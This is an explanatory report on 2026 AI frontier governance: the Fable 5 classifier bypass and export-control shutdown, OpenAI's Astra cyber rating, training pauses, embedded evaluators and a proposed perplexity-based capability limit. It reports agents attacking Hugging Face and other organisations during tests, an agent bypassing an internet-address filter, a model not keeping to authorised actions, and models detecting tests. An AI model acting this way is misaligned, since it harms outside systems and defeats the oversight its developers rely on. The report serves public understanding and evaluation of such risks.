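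This split let the public use most of what the model could do, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. It also made preventing misuse depend far more on the classifiers. An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first needed an account that Anthropic had approved, whereas a Fable 5 customer who fully defeats the classifiers is in effect using Mythos 5.

Anthropic's confidence in those classifiers had risen quickly. On 2 June it wrote that it had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that as far as it knew no other developer had them either. A week later, it said Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough. It had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, although Britain's AI Security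 Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. The 2 June statement may not have reflected the latest engineering work, but the quick change gave readers reason to wonder how settled Anthropic's judgment was.

### The shutdown and its terms

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

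On Friday the government asked Anthropic to take the model down. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and set a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic left the model up. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m.

Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's central requirement, that Anthropic would need a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so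 it had disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

Talks were deadlocked by the following Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change that list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

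By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The company publicly promised to give government testers early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

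### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks called the order reluctant, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to Digital Today, the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and the administration judged the evidence sufficient.

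Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that no phone call had prompted it. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that the order went through no interagency review and that the law required none.

Anthropic says it told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, then received a demand to withdraw the model without any details of the threat. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. It later tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including a competitor's, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

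In both accounts, the government asks Anthropic to withdraw the model, and Anthropic keeps it running until the law compels it to stop. "Fix or withdraw" within 90 minutes could hardly have meant anything but withdraw, since the eventual repair took more than two weeks to agree and deploy. The accounts differ mainly on how much the bypass unlocked. According to Fox Business, administration officials believed that it opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says that it unlocked only tasks within the safety margin, the routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a precaution.

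The public evidence favors Anthropic in this argument. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. More than 100 security leaders made a similar point in an open letter. But Anthropic gave Moussouris the report and ran the comparison with other models itself, and the government may have known things it did not publish. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this concern with the company.

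Officials and Anthropic had no common scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily other people could find the technique. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon finding, that finding would score low on at least the first two. With a shared scale, the two sides could have argued about the same measures in June, though it would not have settled their dispute.

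### What the order could and could not do

Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was offline everywhere less than five hours after the letter arrived, as any customer could confirm by logging in. Governments have rarely managed to withdraw software this way. Solicitors Journal (2026) compares the order with American attempts in the 1990s to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, which failed once free copies were available worldwide. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic had a copy of Fable 5 to keep using. The journal warns that this advantage may not last, because openly published models often catch up with closed ones within months.

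The order took effect quickly, but it cut off Americans as well as the foreign nationals it was aimed at, because Anthropic did not know its customers' citizenship. Even Mythos 5 became unavailable. Anthropic had vetted every organisation that used it, but this did not show which of their employees were foreign nationals. The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff. Limits on users work better when they depend on information the developer already has.

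The order imposed the government's own, stricter rule rather than enforcing Anthropic's limit. Anthropic believed it was within its limit, because it had judged Fable 5's safeguards good enough for general release. The government looked at the same safeguards and disagreed. In terms of the five parts of a limit, the state took over the decision about whether the condition for holding back had been met.

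Other developers noticed the Fable 5 affair. On 26 June, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order. A person familiar with the affair described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Yet the executive order Trump had signed on 2 June set up voluntary pre-release testing and, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), explicitly avoided licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

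It is doubtful that the law allows this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as something other than an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic obeyed the same evening, so the order took effect well before any court could rule on it.

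An analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that developers cannot plan around unpublished criteria. It proposes that the government must first produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours, and that an emergency order should lapse after 30 days without new evidence. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. Requiring a written finding would have slowed the government somewhat in June, but it would also have forced officials to say what they thought the bypass could do, which they still have not done in public.

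### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI introduced its own restriction that summer. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

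OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. On that test, Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

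Those published trials cover a browser and an operating system, while the definition refers to many critical systems. OpenAI either had more evidence than it described or chose the stricter label because it was unsure. In OpenAI's favour, the label brought extra duties and came with delays to Astra's development. But the label also suits OpenAI's marketing. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

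OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but reserve advanced security work for a small group of "alpha testers". It would then widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them. For other users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous cyber requests, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stopping the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse depends on the classifiers and account monitoring around the model.

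This design is much like Fable 5's, and it too depends on safeguards that some users will try to defeat. OpenAI also made both key decisions, declaring in the same document that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient for release.

### Large incumbents and locked-out defenders

One objection to approved lists is that they favour companies that are already large. Glasswing's launch partners include several of the world's biggest technology firms and two major security vendors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A small security company competing with those two had to do without the best tool available. Most foreign firms and governments that wanted access had to wait. The government's intervention narrowed access further, because its letter of 26 June restored Mythos 5 only to selected US organisations.

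Anthropic replies that it chose partners by how many people depend on their software. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, millions of people who never use Mythos benefit. This is a good reason to start with large organisations, but a weaker one to keep access limited to them. Anthropic itself thinks that "hundreds of thousands of organizations" will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 organisations, at most about 0.1% of that number.

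Both developers have since moved towards letting people apply for access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* argues for spreading defensive tools widely among trusted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, by November 2026 security teams and life scientists could each apply to their own verification programme, and the security programme also covered some cheaper models. Letting people apply partly addresses the complaint about incumbents, but the developer still decides who passes, as Anthropic continued to do after it halted general releases at the end of that month.

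Other critics say the restrictions hurt the people they are meant to help. Moussouris argues that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day, and that defence cannot keep up with attackers unless AI models answer them. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals do not care about export rules. In a demonstration, he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. If attackers can already do that with ordinary models, each blocked request from a defender is a loss. The classifier that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back blocks more of defenders' requests.

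Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge this drawback and say they hope to reduce it. The main argument for restricting access is that it gives the makers of important software time to fix it before attackers have equally good tools. Willison, an independent developer, thought the restriction on Mythos Preview was necessary for that reason. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The head start would then end between December 2026 and June 2027.

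The value of that time depends on how fast the flaws get fixed. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching them now takes longer than finding them. This weakens the case for giving everyone the model at once, since many new reports could overwhelm the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. But Mythos can also write patches, and a small company outside the programme has to write its patches with a weaker model.

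## Delayed and paused training at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Restrictions on customers cannot prevent damage that a model does before its release. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own tests of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily paused parts of their training and held back new models. Each company kept the decision on when to resume.

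### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI first paused some of its reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for doing them well. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the RL that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published. Both steps followed the Hugging Face attack, and by then OpenAI had said that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not halt all training. Six days after restarting the large run, it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

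The September pause was wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on the internet addresses it could look up and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with software tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), instead attributed the pause to a series of summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Both accounts may be right, since the 20 September escape explains the timing and the earlier incidents may explain why OpenAI stopped more than that one run.

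OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. It set no date and gave no outside party a role in the decision. A later OpenAI statement described the pause in the past tense but did not say how long it had lasted or what had convinced the company that it could end.

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's own researchers could still have used it.

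### Anthropic's summer pause

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during hacking tests that it had set up wrongly. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. RL environments are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. An environment for practising attacks is risky if the model can reach systems outside it.

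The pause was narrow enough for Anthropic to keep finishing models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August and September, and in September and October. The pause may have slowed one or two of them.

### The measures of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and smaller research projects continued (Sambad English, *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

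Anthropic is using the time partly to reassign staff. It had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers are perhaps the most convincing part of the announcement, because an engineer still working on security in February is not working on pretraining, whatever happens to the January date.

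The rest of Anthropic's work is on its computer systems. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes tightly restricted clusters for the most sensitive models, in-house replacements for third-party software the company now uses, and safety reviews of new training methods before it adopts them. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell whether that figure is reassuring without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

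Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Sambad English reports that some advanced models had not met the standards the company thought necessary for systems of their ability, and that Anthropic had separately limited internal use of one model while testing continued. The pause did not apply to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier.

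The 14-day wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable. It covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", according to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The wait is meant to give staff time to examine a model before it helps to build the next one. During that time, they can still use the model for other work and continue capabilities research with the previous model.

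Amodei calls the wait an experiment and suggests 60 to 90 days for the law he would like Congress to pass. The three training runs that METR dated ended roughly a month to six weeks apart. If a new leading model arrived every 40 days, a 14-day wait would interrupt the cycle of models improving models, but researchers would still have the newest model for 26 days before its successor appeared. With a 60-day wait, the successor would exist before researchers could use the first model at all, so the newest model would always be kept out of the cycle and research would run at least one model behind. With a 90-day wait, research would run at least two models behind.

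### How an outsider could check

Anyone can check the hold on releases by looking at what Anthropic sells. The other measures happen inside the company, but an invited outsider could verify some of them. METR was able to date training runs for models that the public had never seen, so someone with similar access in January could establish whether pretraining had begun. A METR team had been working inside Anthropic since mid-October, so it may also have been able to see whether there was a November start date to postpone.

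To check the 14-day wait, an evaluator would need records of which model each research project used and when. Such records probably exist, since a developer must allocate its computers among projects. METR has already gathered related evidence by asking. Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though the polls were informal and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

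It is harder to decide what counts as capabilities research. If an engineer uses a new model to fix faulty training data, the next model may become both safer and more capable, and the engineer and the evaluator could honestly classify the work differently. An evaluator also cannot easily check whether Anthropic's security is good enough for pretraining to start, because Anthropic has announced the action without publishing a threshold that its security must meet.

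### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic's terms are considerably more generous. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, desks and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

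METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged exchanges and certain details of model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, if METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed material. Anthropic worries about revealing architecture details because an evaluator may also work for its rivals, so METR isolates the team even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

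Few other evaluators get these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish freely. METR was the only one in the top tier.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with four assessors. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thezvi on Substack)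 points out that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than an inspector.

Apollo's terms give it much narrower access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. If an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had restarted a paused run early, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency".

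Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her complaint alongside the promise of "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit credible assessors, but he concludes that the programme does not keep Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting a different commitment, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence,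 which six companies signed on 29 September.

Funding is a problem for both programmes. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) observes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial independence from the company they assess. A consultancy that hopes to keep a large client has a clear reason to be lenient, while METR, a nonprofit that had raised about $71 million in commitments by August, has much less reason to be.

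Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

### What the evaluators have reported

The most important report so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came from a less independent arrangement than the embedded programme. It followed an 11-week investigation that, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted by ETV Bharat, began well before that programme and was separate from it. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so it could remove much of METR's evidence, but METR could disclose the redactions and list the topics affected. Anthropic agreed to narrower redaction categories for the embedded team, so the next report should be fuller, but Anthropic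 may still be able to hide training methods that it regards as part of a model's architecture.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the doubling in the pace of progress, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If METR is right, one of the November measures, the delay to a single pretraining run, does not address the main cause. Another, the wait before using new models in research, does address it, but only for 14 days at a time.

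METR has also examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to its *Updates* page, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing it in the autumn and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's embedded assessors had barely started by December, and Apollo's four months will not end before mid-March 2027.

### What the stops cost and what they earned

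OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The claim is plausible, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to the pause, and Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, although it restricted access at first. But OpenAI made the claim while arguing for standards that would also bind its rivals, and that argument is stronger if pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage. Nobody has shown how many customers, if any, OpenAI lost.

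Amodei likewise refers to "costly delays", according to Scripps News. This delay will probably set Anthropic back by six weeks at most, unless the company extends it. Its remaining researchers can keep improving their methods, so the run that starts in January may be better than the November one would have been. The computers reserved for pretraining can do other paid work in the meantime. Losing more than 100 people from the model-building teams could easily hurt the company more than the delay does.

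Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported, but the rise may not show that investors reward caution. The shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened, after Amodei had published his essay. More than half of the rise therefore came during the day, and index funds were due to buy at the close. Some buyers may also have thought the stock cheap, because Anthropic's market value had reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion.

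Nolan also reports that, over the preceding weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought them overblown. An investor who believed the rumours might have bought the shares because Anthropic seemed further ahead than anyone had realised, rather than to reward it for slowing down. At most, the day's trading shows that a newly listed developer can announce a delay without an immediate collapse in its share price.

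### Too short, or self-serving?

Häggström objects that 14 days is absurdly little. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that the company makes no progress during the waits. The policy would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days, while Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström notes that six generations may be far too many. Assuming no progress during the waits is also generous to Anthropic, because research continues with older models.

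Häggström's larger complaint is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, unconditionally. He sides with those who want the leading developers to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended that position against an essay called *Against SURA*. Amodei rejects a stop partly because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

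If Anthropic stopped for good and nobody followed, its closest competitors would probably reach the same point within months, and the world might gain little more time than Häggström's 84 days. The case for stopping alone therefore rests mostly on the hope that such a dramatic act would persuade governments or other developers to stop as well. Häggström's argument about the 14 days is stronger, since Anthropic could try 30 days, learn much more about how a waiting period works, and remain competitive.

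Other opponents distrust the company more than the number. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. To people who already agree, a delay announced eleven days after the listing can look like publicity. The staff transfers are evidence against this view, because a company that wanted only publicity could have got it without them. But the announcement may be both sincere and good for business, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives until they see what happens in January.

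Some also suspect that the careful companies want to burden their rivals. OpenAI comes close to saying so when it argues that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. Amodei's proposed legislation would make other companies take on burdens that Anthropic has begun to accept. Neither fact shows bad faith, because a company that sincerely thought the risks were grave would ask for the same rules. A fairer test is whether a company would accept a rule that hurt it more than its competitors. The 60-to-90-day wait might be such a rule for Anthropic, if AI is speeding up its research more than its competitors' research, but so far Anthropic has volunteered to wait 14 days.

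## OpenAI's proposal for a common capability limit

On 22 November 2026, eight days before Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a capability limit that all the leading developers would share. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested measuring AI progress by how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a score that no model may beat until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone.

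A shared limit addresses the problem of competitors that don't limit themselves. If two hypothetical companies, Firm A and Firm B, both hold back, neither loses customers to the other. But each can then gain by secretly breaking the agreement while the other keeps it, so someone still has to be able to detect violations.

### What the two OpenAI essays ask for

Pachocki thinks AI may soon speed up research on pretraining. He warned of an avalanche of fundamental advances "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with these advances.

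Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These are programs that read the text a model writes while working through a problem, its chain of thought, and look for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models improve, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models, and how to challenge the arguments for their safety, before anyone uses them.

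On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with their own essay, published by OpenAI. They proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-behaved system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold, and the test at the first would be whether people can still monitor the model. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted developers to use it alongside other evaluations.

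Neither essay contains a number for the first limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki gave no starting date either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI has therefore supplied roughly one of the five parts of a limit, the quantity measured, and part of that is still unnamed "other measurements". The milestone is also vague, because Pachocki did not say whether a new monitor would need to catch 60% of misbehaviour or 99.9%.

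OpenAI's proposal did not specify a number for the limit, which is reasonable in an opening proposal because rivals are more likely to accept a number they helped choose. But OpenAI did not set a limit for itself in the meantime. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, recalls Altman telling a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

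### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, a tester takes a text it has not trained on and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If the text has *n* tokens and those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the log-perplexity is

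*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 1.07. The one bad guess contributes most of the error. A perfect predictor would score zero.

The score is easier to picture as a probability. Raising *e* to the power of −*L* gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the right token. The table shows this probability for each score OpenAI has published, along with the abilities OpenAI associates with that score.

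| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
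| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New ones, which OpenAI cannot name |

The differences look small, but they apply to every token, and a long program contains thousands of tokens. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This makes it hard to choose a limit, because developers learn which abilities come with a score only after a model has reached it. He extrapolated his window of 0.68 to 0.70 from OpenAI's recent progress. To keep unknown abilities from appearing before the monitoring is ready, the first limit would have to be above 0.70.

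The scores come from a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code suits a test because a model is less likely to have seen it on the internet, but it also prevents outsiders from recalculating the scores. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the dataset is small.

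Microsoft has since produced the first comparable score from another company. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 base model on the same code and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Microsoft has promised to keep sharing its pretraining progress but has not agreed to stop at a given score.

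### When the worse predictor gets the lower score

Most developers use different tokenizers, so a score per token depends on how many tokens each tokenizer splits a text into. David Manheim, posting as Davidmanheim (2026), raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day Pachocki's essay appeared. He wrote that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models get lower scores per token and would look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

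Take a passage of 1,200 characters and two invented developers:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 300 | 400 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Total error (tokens × score) | 240 | 264 |
| Error per character | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Firm B's model has the lower score per token but predicts the passage less well, because its total error is higher. Firm B split words into smaller pieces, which lowered the model's average by adding many easy predictions, such as the end of a word whose beginning is already given. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop Firm B but let Firm A continue training the better model.

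Dividing the total error by the number of characters corrects this, since both firms then divide by 1,200. Engineers usually divide by bytes, the units computers store text in, and convert the result to bits. Marin, an open project for building language models, already compares models this way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that developers may need to do the same.

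OpenAI staff replied to Manheim that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the adjustment, but Manheim's complaint was partly about manners, since a company that wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

Other details of the test must also be set in advance. A model predicts better when it can see more of the preceding text, so the same model can get different scores depending on how the tester splits a long document, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains. The choice of text matters more. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from many kinds of writing because a good score on one kind may not carry over to another. A limit measured only on code would stop a developer that specialises in programming sooner than one that trained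 its model mostly on biology papers, even though the second model might be more dangerous.

### What a limit on the score would miss

Log-perplexity measures the base model that pretraining produces, but developers then train that model further and let it reason at length before it answers. Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses. Mint's *Explained* quotes him as saying that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity "even though it leads to a drastic increase in capabilities".

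On thezvi's reading, the published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through later training and the move to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no further than slightly below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have kept that agreement and still built GPT-5.2.

Pachocki could answer that later training only draws out what pretraining has put into the model. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge that later stages let the model use. If so, a limit on the base model would eventually limit everything built on it. But nobody knows how much remains to be drawn out, and a developer that could not improve its base model would have its researchers try to find out. thezvi also doubts that lower scores alone caused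 the leap in mathematics, since many other things improved over the same period.

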